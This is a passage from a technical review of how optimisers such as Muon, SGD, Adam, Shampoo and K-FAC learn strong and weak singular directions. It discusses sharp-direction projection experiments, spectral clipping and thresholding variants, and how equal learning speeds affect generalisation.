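Unlike gradient descent's updates, Muon's don't shrink as the error shrinks, so at a constant step size each mode overshoots its target and then bounces around it. *Muon learns balanced solutions in matrix factorization without slow saddle-to-saddle dynamics* (Rhee, Simon and Karkada, 2026) shows that halving the step size at every step near the end of training makes the modes converge.

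The bouncing affects weak modes most. At a step size of 0.05, each layer's strength can end up as much as 0.05 away from its ideal value. This changes the mode's strength by about 20 per cent when the target is 0.25, compared with 5 per cent when the target is 4. Weak modes reach their targets first but need a smaller step size to settle accurately.

The equal-speed equation also assumes that the layers are aligned with each other and with the target. Rhee and colleagues found that two-layer networks started from small random weights reached this alignment early in training, after which the singular values grew uniformly. They support this with approximate calculations and simulations, but not a full proof. If the starting weights are badly misaligned and the step is too large, the weights can jump back and forth across zero for a long time. Smaller steps or many extra hidden units prevent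 this.

### Adam, Shampoo and K-FAC in the same model

Sabanayagam and Lucey derived the speed of a mode for several other optimisers, again with aligned layers and the full training set at every step. For two layers, the results are:

| Optimiser | Speed of a mode | Learned fractions | A mode with target zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | θ(λ − θ) | Strong modes lead | Shrinks ever more slowly |
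| Muon | √θ sign(λ − θ) | Weak modes lead | Reaches zero in finite time |
| Adam, simplified | θ(λ − θ) / (√θ\|λ − θ\| + ε) | Weak modes lead while gradients are well above ε | Shrinks fast, then slowly |
| Shampoo | θ(λ − θ) / d | Strong modes lead, then weak ones catch up | Shrinks ever more slowly |
| K-FAC, undamped | λ − θ | All equal | Shrinks exponentially |

Adam divides each weight's gradient by its recent size plus a small constant ε. When the gradient is much larger than ε, the division cancels the gradient's size and Adam moves like Muon. When the gradient is much smaller than ε, Adam moves like gradient descent with a larger step. In the example, the weakest mode's gradient starts at about 0.008, far above the usual ε of 0.00000001, so the model predicts that weak modes finish first.

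Rabinowitz, however, found that Adam learned strong modes first in small linear networks. The difference may come from an assumption that the model makes only for Adam. Because Adam rescales individual weights, the model requires each mode to sit in a single entry of each weight matrix. Rabinowitz's target matrices were random, which spreads every mode over many entries. In a simulation by Vasudeva and colleagues, Adam learned the modes more evenly than gradient descent, but its weights took time to line up with the data's singular directions.

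Shampoo multiplies the gradient on both sides by matrices built from all past gradients. In the table, d begins as a constant and grows with the gradients a mode has received. Early on, d has hardly changed, so Shampoo behaves like gradient descent. Once past gradients dominate d, a mode's growth no longer depends on its target. The accumulated gradients also make an established mode harder to remove.

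K-FAC divides the gradient by an approximation of the curvature. This cancels the factor θ that comes from multiplying two layers, so the modes follow the one-layer equation. K-FAC is therefore the only optimiser in the table that keeps the learned fraction equal across modes. It needs a damping constant for the division to be stable, and modes much weaker than this constant grow slowly, as they do under gradient descent.

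### Rare classes as weak directions

Images aren't whitened, and classes can differ in size, so Vasudeva and colleagues solved a case with unwhitened inputs and unequal classes. Their model is a one-layer linear network under squared loss, trained on Gaussian clouds of points, one for each class. The class centres are perpendicular and have length one, σ² is the variance within each cloud, and pₖ is the share of examples in class k. Each class then has its own mode. Under gradient descent, mode k approaches its final strength pₖ/(pₖ + σ²) at the rate pₖ + σ², so the network learns common classes first. With exact flattening and no momentum, every mode grows at rate one until it reaches the same final strength as under gradient descent.

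With three classes that make up 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the examples and σ² = 0.125, gradient descent brings the classes to half their final strengths at times 1.11, 1.63 and 2.13, respectively. The flattened updates do so at 0.40, 0.35 and 0.31, so the rarest class reaches half strength first. Both methods end at the same weights, so the advantage on rare classes exists only part-way through training. Vasudeva and colleagues proved that this advantage grows at least linearly until the rarest class is fitted. They also proved a similar gap between the flattened updates and normalised gradient descent, which gives every update the same overall size but keeps the gradient's unequal proportions.

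Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern under cross-entropy in *Muon in Associative Memory Learning*. Their one-layer model stores pairs of questions and answers, each with its own perpendicular direction. After t steps of gradient descent, the loss on a pair is inversely proportional to its frequency times t, so a pair that is 100 times rarer has 100 times the loss. Under Muon without momentum, the loss on every pair falls exponentially, at nearly the same rate. It falls exponentially because the steps have a fixed length, which keeps the margins growing even when the errors are tiny. The rates are nearly equal because Muon flattens the gradient's singular values.

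Neither result applies to features that share a singular direction. The earlier example had two features that always occur together, one twice as strong as the other. The gradient there is a single vector, and Muon can change its length but not the 2 to 1 ratio between its entries. The strong feature still delays the weak one, by a factor of 2.2 instead of 11, and still accounts for four-fifths of the margin.

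Unequal input variances can cause a similar problem. Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob explain grokking with a one-output linear model in which one feature learns very slowly because its variance is tiny. They fix this by multiplying the gradient by the inverse of the input covariance. Making the gradient's singular values equal would not be enough, because the gradient of a one-output linear model has only one singular value.

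### The step-size sweep

A dominant direction also slows the others by limiting the step size they all share. Nguyen and colleagues derived the corresponding limit for Muon. Replacing the gradient with UVᵀ in their bound on the loss gives a change of at most

−η(σ₁ + … + σₘ) + ½λη²m

where σ₁ to σₘ are the gradient's singular values, m is their number and λ is now the largest curvature. This is negative when

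η < (2/λ) × (average singular value)

Gradient descent's limit on η is 2/λ. For singular values of 8, 1 and 1, the average is 3.3, so Muon's limit is 3.3 times as large.

Because of the averaging, Muon's longest guaranteed step is never longer than gradient descent's. At its limit, gradient descent moves the weights by 16/λ along the top direction and by 2/λ along each of the other two, a total distance of 16.2/λ. Muon moves them by 6.7/λ along each of the three, a total of 11.5/λ. But a larger share of Muon's step goes to the weak directions, which move 3.3 times as far in this example. When the average singular value drops below one, as it does near a minimum, Muon's limit on η is smaller than gradient descent's.

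Nguyen and colleagues trained CifarNet without batch normalisation, using a range of constant step sizes for its convolutional layers. At the larger step sizes, SGD diverged with or without momentum, while Muon's loss kept falling smoothly. During the first 50 steps, SGD's weights and gradients grew rapidly, and Muon's stayed under control.

This is good evidence that Muon is more stable over that range, but it doesn't show that flattening is the reason. Under SGD, a growing gradient produces a longer step, which can make the gradient grow further. Muon's steps have a fixed length, so this feedback can't occur. The sweep did not include normalised SGD, which also takes fixed-length steps but keeps the singular values unequal.

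Rhee and colleagues found that Muon never diverges in matrix factorisation, but its fixed steps can still fail on real networks. Nguyen and colleagues trained a CifarNet using Muon with a step size of 0.25. Its validation accuracy was still below 50 per cent after eight epochs without normalisation, but passed 80 per cent with FrobNorm.

### Learning faster at the same step size

Nguyen and colleagues also compared the two optimisers with batch normalisation restored, using the same starting step size of 0.05 and five runs each. Muon reached every validation accuracy they checked, from 70 to 91 per cent, several epochs before SGD, and the gap widened at higher accuracies. They say the equal step sizes isolate the effect of Muon's update, but the steps can still differ in length. In a layer with 64 singular values, a Muon step at the starting step size moves the weights by 0.05 × √64 = 0.4,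 while the length of an SGD step depends on the gradient. Part of the gap could therefore come from longer steps.

In a second comparison, each optimiser used its own best step size, 0.1 for Muon and 0.01 for SGD, and Muon was still ahead. Those values reportedly come from the sweep without batch normalisation, which stopped at 0.01, so SGD's step size may have been too small once normalisation was restored.

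### CifarNet accuracy after tuning

Zhang and Lin tuned each optimiser more carefully on a CifarNet with two million parameters. They trained on 45,000 images, chose the step size and momentum by accuracy on the other 5,000, and averaged over 20 random seeds. Then they retrained on all 50,000 images with 20 new seeds and measured accuracy on the test set:

| Optimiser for the six convolutional layers | Settings tried | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
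|---|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum | 60 | 92.37% | 68.80% |
| AdamW | 4 | 92.37% | 68.93% |
| Muon | 60 | 93.88% | 72.12% |

On CIFAR-10, Muon makes about a fifth fewer errors than either of the other two optimizers. The standard errors are at most 0.06 points, so the differences are unlikely to be due to chance. These runs used no weight decay, which makes AdamW equivalent to Adam.

Tuning could account for some of the difference. On both datasets, SGD's best step size and momentum were the largest in the search range, 0.24 and 0.95, and AdamW's best step size on CIFAR-100 was also the largest in its range, so better settings may lie outside those ranges. All other parameters used SGD with step sizes from a recipe by Keller Jordan, who introduced Muon, and these weren't retuned for each optimiser. Even so, this is the best evidence here that changing only the updates to the convolutional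 layers improves a small image classifier.

Nobody measured how fast the singular directions grew in these runs, so the result doesn't show that equal speeds caused the improvement. Batch noise could also explain the improvement. Zhang and Lin estimated that the gradient noise in CifarNet is heavy-tailed, meaning that occasional batches produce very large gradient errors. Their tail index was between 1.12 and 1.25, where 2 corresponds to Gaussian noise. A fixed-length step limits the damage from such a batch, although Zhang and Lin also clipped large gradients for every optimiser.

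### Experiments with imbalanced images

If weak directions matter, Muon should help most where they carry the information needed at test time. Vasudeva and colleagues tested this on a version of coloured MNIST in which colour matches the label for 99 per cent of the training images and digit shapes lie in the weaker components. They trained a four-layer MLP for 500 epochs, using the whole training set for each update.

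All the optimisers soon classified the images with the usual colour almost perfectly. On images with the opposite colour, Muon did better, particularly early in training. The controls were normalised SGD with momentum and Signum, which uses only the sign of each momentum entry. Both take steps of a fixed size, so unlike the step-size sweep, this experiment separates the effect of flattening from that of normalising. Muon used only one Newton–Schulz iteration per step, which flattens the singular values only partly, but exact flattening without momentum also beat its normalised counterparts.

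Vasudeva and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on a version of CIFAR-10 with 5,000 training images in each of five classes and 250 in each of the other five, using batches of 2,048 images. After one epoch, or about 13 steps, accuracy on the rare classes was around 20 per cent with Muon and below 10 per cent with the two controls. The optimisers performed similarly when all classes had the same number of images. Muon also led on the rare classes of an imbalanced CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-50, but the degree of imbalance mattered less there.

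The early gap fits the theory well, since rare classes form weak modes and the advantage should be largest at the start. The later accuracies are less certain because the researchers chose the step size and momentum by accuracy on the rare classes, apparently using the test images. They also reused the settings chosen for the 20 to 1 imbalance when they tried milder imbalances.

Another test used images of digits joined to photographs. The photograph always matched the label, while the digit matched it in 95 per cent of the images. A ResNet-34 trained with Muon was more accurate on its hardest group of images than one trained with SGD. To find out what the networks had learned, Vasudeva and colleagues froze the features and retrained only the last layer on data with balanced groups. Accuracy on the hardest group was then much higher for Muon, Shampoo and Adam than for SGD, so the features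 learned with those three optimisers contained more information about the photographs.

Adam's results weaken the case for singular directions as the explanation, because Adam rescales individual weights without computing any singular directions. It was behind Muon early in that experiment but eventually reached a similar accuracy, and on coloured MNIST there was no clear gap between Adam and Shampoo. Giving rare groups more weight in the loss helped normalised SGD more than switching to Muon did, but it requires knowing which images belong to the rare groups.

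## Removing, clipping or keeping only the top directions

Muon changes how fast a layer learns in every direction at once, so we can't tell from a better result whether the strong directions were doing harm or the weak ones were getting updates that were too small. To separate these explanations, researchers have blocked a few directions during training or capped their strength. Some experiments act on the sharpest directions of the Hessian, and others on the singular values of each layer's update.

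### Training without the sharpest directions

When a network sorts inputs into k classes, the Hessian of its loss usually has about k eigenvalues far larger than the rest. Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer observed in 2018 that, soon after training starts, the gradient lies almost entirely in the span of their eigenvectors. This suggested that a network could learn ten classes by moving in only ten directions at a time.

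Song, Ahn and Yun (2025), in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, tested this with two altered versions of SGD. Let g be the gradient of a batch, η the step size, θ the list of all the network's weights, and P the projection onto the top k eigenvectors at the current step. The two updates are

Dom-SGD: θ ← θ − ηPg

Bulk-SGD: θ ← θ − η(I − P)g

Dom-SGD keeps only the sharpest directions, and Bulk-SGD keeps everything else. (The word "bulk" here means the flatter directions of the Hessian, and has nothing to do with the random part of a weight spectrum.)

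| Network | Data | Step size |
|---|---|---|
| Three-layer tanh MLP, 200 units per layer | 5,000 MNIST images | 0.01 |
| Three-layer ReLU CNN, 32 channels per layer | 5,000 CIFAR-10 images | 0.001 |
| Two-layer transformer | 1,000 sentences labelled by sentiment | 0.001 |

All three used squared loss and batches of 50. Each run began with ordinary SGD and switched once the share of the gradient in the sharp directions, averaged over recent steps, passed 0.95. This share is the length of Pg divided by the length of g.

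After the switch, Dom-SGD stopped lowering the training loss, which rose slowly over a long run. Bulk-SGD lowered the loss as well as ordinary SGD did, although it discarded most of each update. The CNN had reached only about 53 per cent training accuracy at the switch, so there was still plenty to learn. Dom-SGD also stalled under cross-entropy, and with a VGG-11 and a ResNet-8 on the same CIFAR-10 images. For an MLP on the full MNIST training set, test accuracy followed the same pattern as the loss.

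### Why most of a gradient can be useless

Song and colleagues explain the result using a problem with two weights, x and y, and the loss ½(1000x² + y²). At each step, SGD randomly adds 100xy to this loss or subtracts it, then uses the gradient of the result. On average, this gradient equals that of the original loss. The step size is 0.0001.

The weight x falls almost to zero within a few dozen steps, while y needs about 6,900 steps to halve. The noise then keeps x slightly away from zero. At x = 0.01 and y = 0.5, the gradient is (10, 0.5), so 99.9 per cent of its length lies along x, but y accounts for 0.125 of the remaining loss of 0.175.

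Each step moves x a tenth of the way back to zero, and the noise pushes it by 0.005 one way or the other. Steps along x alone therefore make no lasting progress; only steps along y do. The loss surface is like a valley with steep walls and a gently sloping floor. SGD bounces between the walls, so its gradient mostly points across the valley.

If this account is right, the alignment should vanish without batch noise, and it nearly did. When Song and colleagues switched the MNIST network from SGD to full-batch gradient descent, the share in the sharp directions dropped from nearly one to nearly zero, and it jumped back when they switched back to SGD. The loss curve barely changed either time. Larger batches also gave smaller shares with similar loss curves.

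With large steps, the gradient aligns with the sharp directions even without noise. In full-batch gradient descent with a step size of 0.1, the largest Hessian eigenvalue rose to the stability limit of 2/0.1 = 20 and stayed near it. The weights then oscillated along the sharp directions because the steps were slightly too long for those directions. Keeping only the sharp part of the update again stopped progress, and removing it again did no harm.

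Momentum already does some of Bulk-SGD's work. Song and colleagues measured an effective step size for each part of the gradient, meaning how far the weights moved along that part relative to its size. For full-batch training of the MNIST network, with a step size of 0.01 for gradient descent and 0.001 for Adam, the averages over the first 1,000 steps were:

| Optimiser | Sharp directions | Other directions |
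|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Gradient descent with momentum 0.9 | 0.0012 | 0.1005 |
| Adam with momentum | 0.036 | 0.73 |

Momentum made the step along the flatter directions ten times as large, while successive gradients along the sharp directions largely cancelled. Experiments that compare an intervention with plain SGD therefore overstate the benefit of adding it to SGD with momentum.

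Still, a network may not need thousands of directions. Song and colleagues point to earlier work that trained a ResNet-8 on CIFAR-10 in only 15 dimensions without losing test accuracy. That work took the 15 dimensions from the path the weights had followed in training. In the two-weight problem, the same method would pick out a direction close to y, the flat direction.

### What the sharp directions contribute

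Song and colleagues switched only after the gradient had aligned with the sharp directions, when the network could already have learned what it would from them. Zakarin and Singh (2025), in *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions*, varied when they switched for an MLP trained on 5,000 MNIST images. When they switched at step 30, Dom-SGD kept lowering the loss until about step 50 and then stalled. Bulk-SGD was slower than ordinary SGD during this early period. So the sharp directions are useful at the very start of training, which fits with networks learning their strongest modes first, but they soon stop helping.

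Zakarin and Singh also trained networks with Bulk-SGD from the first step. A CNN on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images reached these test accuracies, in per cent, where the two figures for Bulk-SGD come from estimating the Hessian on 200 and on 500 images:

| Step size | SGD | Bulk-SGD, 10 directions removed | Bulk-SGD, 5 directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 42.0 | 42.3, 42.4 | 40.7, 39.4 |
| 0.01 | 54.8 | 53.9, 53.5 | 37.8, 34.6 |

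The low scores in the last column are probably cases of an instability that appeared in many settings. Under SGD, the largest Hessian eigenvalues rose and then levelled off. Under Bulk-SGD they kept rising, and so did the eigenvalues below them. Bulk-SGD can tolerate extreme curvature along the directions it blocks, because it takes no steps there. But it still takes steps along the other directions, so training can become unstable once the largest eigenvalue among those passes the stability limit.

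The sharp part of the gradient therefore seems to limit the curvature. Song and colleagues saw the same effect in their MNIST network, where Dom-SGD lowered the largest eigenvalues and Bulk-SGD raised them faster than SGD did. They suspect that batch noise along the sharp directions nudges the network towards flatter regions.

Zakarin and Singh trained with SGD for 6,000 steps, then switched to Bulk-SGD and raised the step size. The loss fell faster than under SGD with the same larger step size, until the run became unstable. They also tried separate step sizes for the sharp and flat directions. Longer steps along the flat directions gave the lowest training loss, but the best test accuracy came from settings that gave the sharp directions relatively more weight.

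These results are consistent with sharp directions slowing learning in the others mainly by limiting the step size. With the step size unchanged, blocking the sharp directions made no clear difference in Song and colleagues' runs. Zakarin and Singh saw a lower final training loss from most switch points, along with smoother loss curves, which they attribute to less noise. The clear speed-up came with a larger step size.

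The experiments can't rule out gradient starvation. Blocking a direction freezes what the network has already learned along it, but the network keeps using it. A strong feature would therefore still make the network confident and weaken the error signal for everything else. Most of these runs also use squared loss, which couples features less than cross-entropy does and so makes starvation harder to see.

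### Finding the noisy directions without the Hessian

Computing ten Hessian eigenvectors at every step is affordable for a small MLP but not for large networks. Nicolas, Maouche and colleagues (2026), in *DOME*, replace them with directions that need only gradients. At each step, the method does the following:

1. Compute a separate gradient for every image in the batch and subtract the batch average from each.
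2. Use these deviations to update a running estimate of the directions along which single-image gradients vary most.
3. Remove those directions from the batch gradient, and pass the rest to the optimiser.

Cross-entropy loss links the gradient covariance to the Hessian. The gradient for one image is Jᵀ(p − e), where J holds the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to the weights, p the predicted probabilities and e the one-hot label. If labels were drawn from p, the covariance of these gradients would equal the average of Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J. This matrix is the Gauss–Newton part of the Hessian, and Zakarin and Singh found that it accounts for nearly all the curvature along the sharp directions. Real labels don't follow the network's predictions, especially early in training, so the match is only approximate.

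Nicolas and colleagues trained a ResNet-8 with 78,000 weights on CIFAR-10 for 50 epochs, with five seeds, a step size of 0.1, momentum of 0.9 and batches of 16. They removed 100 directions, the square of the number of classes, which discarded most of the gradient's length. At the same step, the filtered runs had slightly lower training loss and slightly higher accuracy than the unfiltered ones. A ResNet-18 trained on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, behaved the same way with 200 directions removed. These runs used a full dataset and momentum, so they extend the earlier result beyond 5,000 images and plain SGD.

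Filtering mattered much more when the gradient was also distorted in another way, such as by compression. Nicolas and colleagues compressed each gradient by projecting it onto random directions and reconstructing it, which adds an error that grows with the gradient's length. On MNIST, the accuracy of ordinary Adam fell quickly as compression increased, while Adam on filtered gradients stayed substantially more accurate. At a compression factor of 1,000, removing ten or fewer directions already helped, removing about 100 worked best, and removing far more lowered accuracy.

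### From Hessian directions to a layer's singular directions

Bulk-SGD blocks updates along some Hessian eigenvectors, but this does not block updates along a layer's top singular direction, because those eigenvectors span all the layers of the network and the singular direction belongs to one matrix.

A layer's sharpest direction can be related to the top singular direction of its weights. In the K-FAC approximation, the sharpest direction combines the top direction of the layer's incoming features, often the average activation, with a direction in the backpropagated errors. Much of what Bulk-SGD removes could therefore be changes along the average activation. But the average activation need not be a singular direction of the layer's weights, so Song and colleagues' result doesn't show that a network can do without updates to the top singular direction of a weight matrix. Testing that requires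 intervening on the matrices themselves.

### Flattening only part of an update

In Spectrally Targeted Muon, Goyal and Ramkumar choose a threshold τ and set only the singular values above it, or only those below it, to one. They do this without an SVD. If M is the momentum matrix, the eigenvalues of MᵀM − τ²I are positive for singular values of M above τ and negative for those below. Replacing each eigenvalue with its sign gives a matrix S, and ½(I + S) projects onto the input directions whose singular values are above τ.

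One experiment compared versions of Muon on a six-layer CNN trained on CIFAR-10 for eight epochs, with batches of 500 images and 20 runs per setting. Full Muon, which flattens all the singular values, reached 93.5 per cent accuracy. Flattening only those above 1 gave 93.4 per cent, a difference within the noise, and lower thresholds did equally well. Accuracy dropped significantly when the threshold rose from 1 to 5, again from 5 to 10, and again with no flattening, which is SGD with momentum. Flattening only the values below the threshold gave about the same accuracy as SGD, and accuracy fell as the threshold rose.

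In this network the important singular values were mostly larger than 1, so a threshold of 1 flattened most of the spectrum. The result shows only that the few values below 1 don't need raising. The losses at thresholds of 5 and 10 suggest that shrinking just a handful of top directions isn't enough.

Those losses are hard to interpret because every variant used the step size from a recipe designed for Muon. With a threshold of 5, a singular value of 6 shrinks to 1 but a value of 4 stays at 4, so that middle direction takes a step four times as long as the recipe was designed for. Some of the drift towards SGD's accuracy may come from these overlong steps, and tuning the step size separately for each threshold would show how much.

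### The language model and the scale of the momentum

On a 12-layer language model, the pattern reversed. Goyal and Ramkumar trained it on 800 million tokens of web text for 1,530 steps. These are some of the final validation losses, where lower is better:

| Update | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| Muon | 3.280 |
| Only values below 0.003 set to one | 3.309 |
| AdamW, with a gradual increase in step size at the start | 3.396 |
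| Only values above 0.0001 set to one | 3.425 |
| No flattening, momentum divided by its top singular value | 3.591 |
| Only values above 0.003 set to one | 3.875 |

Flattening all but the few strongest directions now worked almost as well as Muon, and flattening only the few strongest was worse than flattening nothing. The explanation lies in the scale of the numbers. Every singular value of the momentum was far below one in this model, so setting a value to one always enlarged it. The example below applies the same operations to three values with the same ratios at two scales:

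| | Scale of the CNN | Scale of the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 8, 2, 0.5 | 0.008, 0.002, 0.0005 |
| Threshold | 1 | 0.001 |
| Values above the threshold set to one | 1, 1, 0.5 | 1, 1, 0.0005 |
| Values below the threshold set to one | 8, 2, 1 | 0.008, 0.002, 1 |

In the CNN, flattening the top brings the strong directions down to the level of the weak ones. In the language model, flattening the top makes the weak directions barely move, so the network trains only in its top directions. Flattening the bottom instead nearly removes the top directions from the update.

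Read this way, the language model results reproduce Song and colleagues' finding at the level of single layers. With its few strongest directions nearly frozen, the model came within 0.03 of Muon's loss, even though the flattened directions held only about 13 per cent of the momentum's summed squares. With only the strongest directions moving, it led AdamW early but lost that lead within a few hundred steps, much as Dom-SGD stopped making progress after a few dozen. Raising the step size in this second setup from 0.05 to 0.49, with a threshold of 0.003, worsened the loss from 3.875 to 4.800.

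The fixed thresholds are a weakness of both experiments because the scale of a gradient depends partly on how the loss is written. Summing the loss over a batch of 500 images instead of averaging it multiplies every singular value by 500, so a threshold of 1 has a different effect. Layers also differ in scale. In the top-flattening runs on the language model, a matrix whose singular values were all below the threshold received only its raw momentum and practically stopped training. A threshold set relative to each matrix's own spectrum, which Goyal and Ramkumar suggest for future work, would avoid both problems.

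### Updates that turn the weights and updates that stretch them

Flattening also affects the singular values of the weights. Goyal and Ramkumar track this with the isospectral tangent measure, the share of an update that rotates the singular vectors of a weight matrix W without changing its singular values. These rotations are small steps along the curved surface formed by all matrices with the same singular values as W.

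We can find this share for an update Z by writing Z in the singular basis of the weights W as UᵀZV, where the columns of U and V are the singular vectors of W. In this basis, small turns of the singular vectors produce only matrices of the form AΣ − ΣB, where Σ is the diagonal matrix of singular values and A and B are antisymmetric (swapping rows and columns flips every sign). Antisymmetric matrices have zeros on the diagonal, so these turns never produce a nonzero diagonal entry.

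It can produce any off-diagonal entries. For directions i and j, there are two entries to match and two rates of turning to choose, and the equations have a solution whenever σᵢ and σⱼ differ. The measure is therefore the share of the summed squares of UᵀZV that lies off the diagonal. For example, suppose UᵀZV is

```
| 1  2 |
| 2  0 |
```

The squares sum to 9, of which 8 lie off the diagonal, so the share is 0.89. Goyal and Ramkumar plot −ln(1 − share), which is 2.2 here. An update that only strengthens an existing singular direction scores zero.

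In the CNN, flattening the top values gave a higher score than Muon, especially late in training, while raising the small values gave a lower score than SGD. In the language model, both the ranking and the roles of the two variants reversed. In both networks, then, the strongest directions of the update overlap most with the weights' existing singular directions. Large steps along these directions strengthen weight directions that are already strong, and shrinking those steps keeps the spectrum of the weights flat.

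However, the lower loss did not come from a flat spectrum. AdamW greatly reduced the effective rank of the language model's weights and still trained well. The variants that flattened only the weak directions kept about the same effective rank as Muon, but most had clearly higher losses.

### Clipping

Yi (2026), in *MuCon*, defines clipping as replacing each singular value σ with min(σ, τ), which caps the strong directions at the threshold τ and leaves the weak ones unchanged. With τ = 2, singular values of 8, 1 and 1 become 2, 1 and 1. The clipped matrix is the closest to the original, measured by summed squared differences, of all matrices whose top singular value is at most τ.

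Clipping a matrix means subtracting the excess, which in this example is the rank-one matrix 6u₁v₁ᵀ. This takes little computation if few singular values exceed the threshold τ. Methods that avoid an SVD work poorly when many values lie close to τ, because a tiny numerical error can put a value on the wrong side. Yi's paper covers these computations and reports no training runs. But at a threshold of 1, clipping is the same operation as Goyal and Ramkumar's flattening of the top values, so their 93.4 per cent is also a result for clipping in a small CNN.

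*Musec* (Liu, Wang and Luo, 2026) puts the clipped matrix back into the running average of gradients, so that one very large gradient can't dominate the momentum for many steps. In practice it uses a smooth version of clipping, which replaces each singular value σ with Dσ/√(σ² + D²), where D is the cap. With D = 1, singular values of 8, 1 and 0.1 become 0.99, 0.71 and 0.10.

Liu and colleagues trained language models of three sizes with step sizes between 0.01 and 0.8. Musec matched Muon at well-chosen step sizes. At the largest step size, Muon diverged in all three models, while Musec and SPECTRA, a method that clips the update without changing the running average, stayed stable. With a step size of 0.2, the largest singular values of Muon's weight matrices reached 300 to 400, compared with less than 10 under either clipping method. Liu and colleagues attribute this to Muon's full-length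 steps along directions where the gradient is weak. Part of the clipping methods' advantage may come from tuning, since the researchers could choose among six caps for them, while Muon has no such setting.

Clipping doesn't amplify any direction, but its success can still fit the finding that weak directions need amplifying, because only the ratios between directions matter once the step size is tuned. If the cap lies below most of the singular values, clipping makes most of them equal, and a larger step size then amplifies the weak directions. Clipping behaves like SGD when the cap is high and like Muon when it is low.

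*Muon^p* (Dong and Sawin, 2026) falls between SGD and Muon. It uses no threshold and instead raises each singular value to a power p between 0 and 1. With p = ½, the values 8, 1 and 0.1 become 2.83, 1 and 0.32. Dong and Sawin report that it works especially well for fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model) when the model has billions of weights.

### Random singular values

The sharpest challenge to all of these recipes comes from Shumaylov, Da Costa and colleagues (2026), in *Muon is Not That Special*. They compared several ways of changing the singular values of an update on language models, with a sweep of step sizes for each. The table applies them to the values 8, 1 and 0.1, before any overall rescaling:

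| Method | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Muon | Set every value to one | 1, 1, 1 |
| TruncatedSGD | Set the largest few per cent to zero | 0, 1, 0.1 |
| Freon, at one of its best settings | Raise each value to the power −⅓ | 0.5, 1, 2.15 |
| Kaon | Replace each value with noise | Three unrelated numbers between 0 and 1 |

TruncatedSGD beat SGD but fell well short of Muon. This fits Goyal and Ramkumar's language model result, where nearly removing the top directions worked only when combined with raising the rest. Freon gives weaker directions longer steps than strong ones, and it closely matched Muon.

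Kaon keeps the singular directions of the gradient but replaces their strengths with noise. It produces the noise by repeatedly applying the formula 4.1x(1 − x²)² to each strength x. A small value roughly quadruples at each repetition until it reaches a range where the formula is chaotic, after which its values are practically unpredictable.

Kaon shows that the singular values of an update don't have to be equal. It is weaker evidence against the idea that equal speeds help, because over many steps its random strengths give all persistent directions nearly the same speed, as Muon does at every step. Suppose a direction persists for 20 steps and its strength at each step is chosen uniformly at random between 0 and 1. It moves about 10 units in total, give or take 1.3, whether its gradient was strong or weak.

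Shumaylov and colleagues instead conclude that the step size is what matters. The further an update departs from the gradient, the less it follows the direction of steepest descent, but it may also meet less curvature and so allow a longer step. An optimiser gains from this only if its step size suits its updates. In a simplified model, they find that Muon's fixed-size updates make a good step size easy to maintain.

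If the step size is what matters, SGD with a step size tuned well at each stage of training should come close to Muon on a small CNN. If the weak directions need a larger share of each update, SGD should fall short, and Kaon should do about as well as Muon. Measuring when each mode reaches its threshold in these runs would test this more directly than comparing losses and accuracies, as these studies do.

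## What is lost and gained when all directions learn at one speed

Learning weak directions slowly can be an advantage. If the strong directions of the data carry the class information and the weak ones carry mostly noise, a network that learns the strong directions first lets training stop before it fits the noise.

Suppose a one-layer linear model is trained on 200 examples whose inputs have 100 uncorrelated components, ten with variance 1 and 90 with variance 0.01. The part of the target that the inputs can explain has variance 1, and so do the random label errors. For each component the model fits completely, the label errors add 1/200 to the test error, whatever the component's variance. This is because a weaker component gets a larger error in its weight, but that error multiplies smaller inputs.

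The table gives the lowest test error during training and when the model reaches it. The test error leaves out the label errors that no model can predict.

| Inputs | Signal only in the ten strong components | Signal only in the 90 weak components |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.048 at time 3 | 0.36 at time 117 |
| Whitened | 0.33 at time 1.1 | 0.33 at time 1.1 |

Unequal speeds cut the best error to about a seventh of what equal speeds give when the signal is in the strong components. When the signal is in the weak ones, they make training 100 times longer and the result slightly worse. If training runs to the end, the error is 0.5 in all four cases, so the order of learning affects this model only if training stops early.

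### What a half-trained network contains

In a linear network, gradient descent from small weights passes close to solutions of increasing rank. Dragutinović and Ranganath proved in *To Use or not to Use Muon* that Spectral GD, which is Muon with an exact SVD and no momentum, takes a different route. It passes through copies of the target whose singular values are all capped at the same level, and the cap rises during training. For targets of 4, 1 and 0.25, the stages are:

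| Stage | Gradient descent | Loss left | Spectral GD | Loss left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 0, 0 | 6.2% | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 86% |
| 2 | 4, 1, 0 | 0.4% | 1, 1, 0.25 | 53% |
| 3 | 4, 1, 0.25 | 0 | 4, 1, 0.25 | 0 |

Spectral GD's intermediate solutions have full rank from the start. Both methods end at the same matrix here, but when many solutions fit the training data equally well, the path training takes can also determine which one the network learns.

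Dragutinović and Ranganath tested this with a linear network that has seven kinds of input and seven kinds of output. Each kind of input has its own code for the numbers 1 to 4, and the task is always to turn the number into the same output vector. Each kind of input has its own first layer and each kind of output has its own last layer, but all share a 64 × 64 middle matrix. They trained the network on only 14 of the 49 combinations of input and output.

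With SGD, the network also gave the right answers on the 35 combinations it had never seen, and the shared matrix had a rank of about four. With Spectral GD, it fitted the 14 training combinations perfectly but failed on most of the others, and the shared matrix had a much higher effective rank. According to an earlier analysis of the same task, a solution that works for every combination receives gradient from all of them, so under gradient descent it grows exponentially faster than one that works for a single combination. Spectral GD removes this speed advantage.

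This is good evidence that learning all directions at the same speed can change the final solution as well as the path to it. The evidence comes from an artificial linear task built to have a shared rule, and the comparison used Spectral GD, not Muon.

### A pixel that gives away the answer

In a second experiment, Dragutinović and Ranganath trained a small CNN on MNIST using Muon with momentum. In every training image, they brightened one pixel whose position depended on the digit, so the network could classify the images without using the digits' shapes. They then measured accuracy on images without the brightened pixel.

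With SGD, Adam and Muon, this accuracy rose, peaked and then fell as the network came to rely on the pixel. SGD reached the highest peak because the network trained with it relied on the shapes alone for longer. This advantage is useful only if training stops near the peak, and finding the peak requires some images without the pixel.

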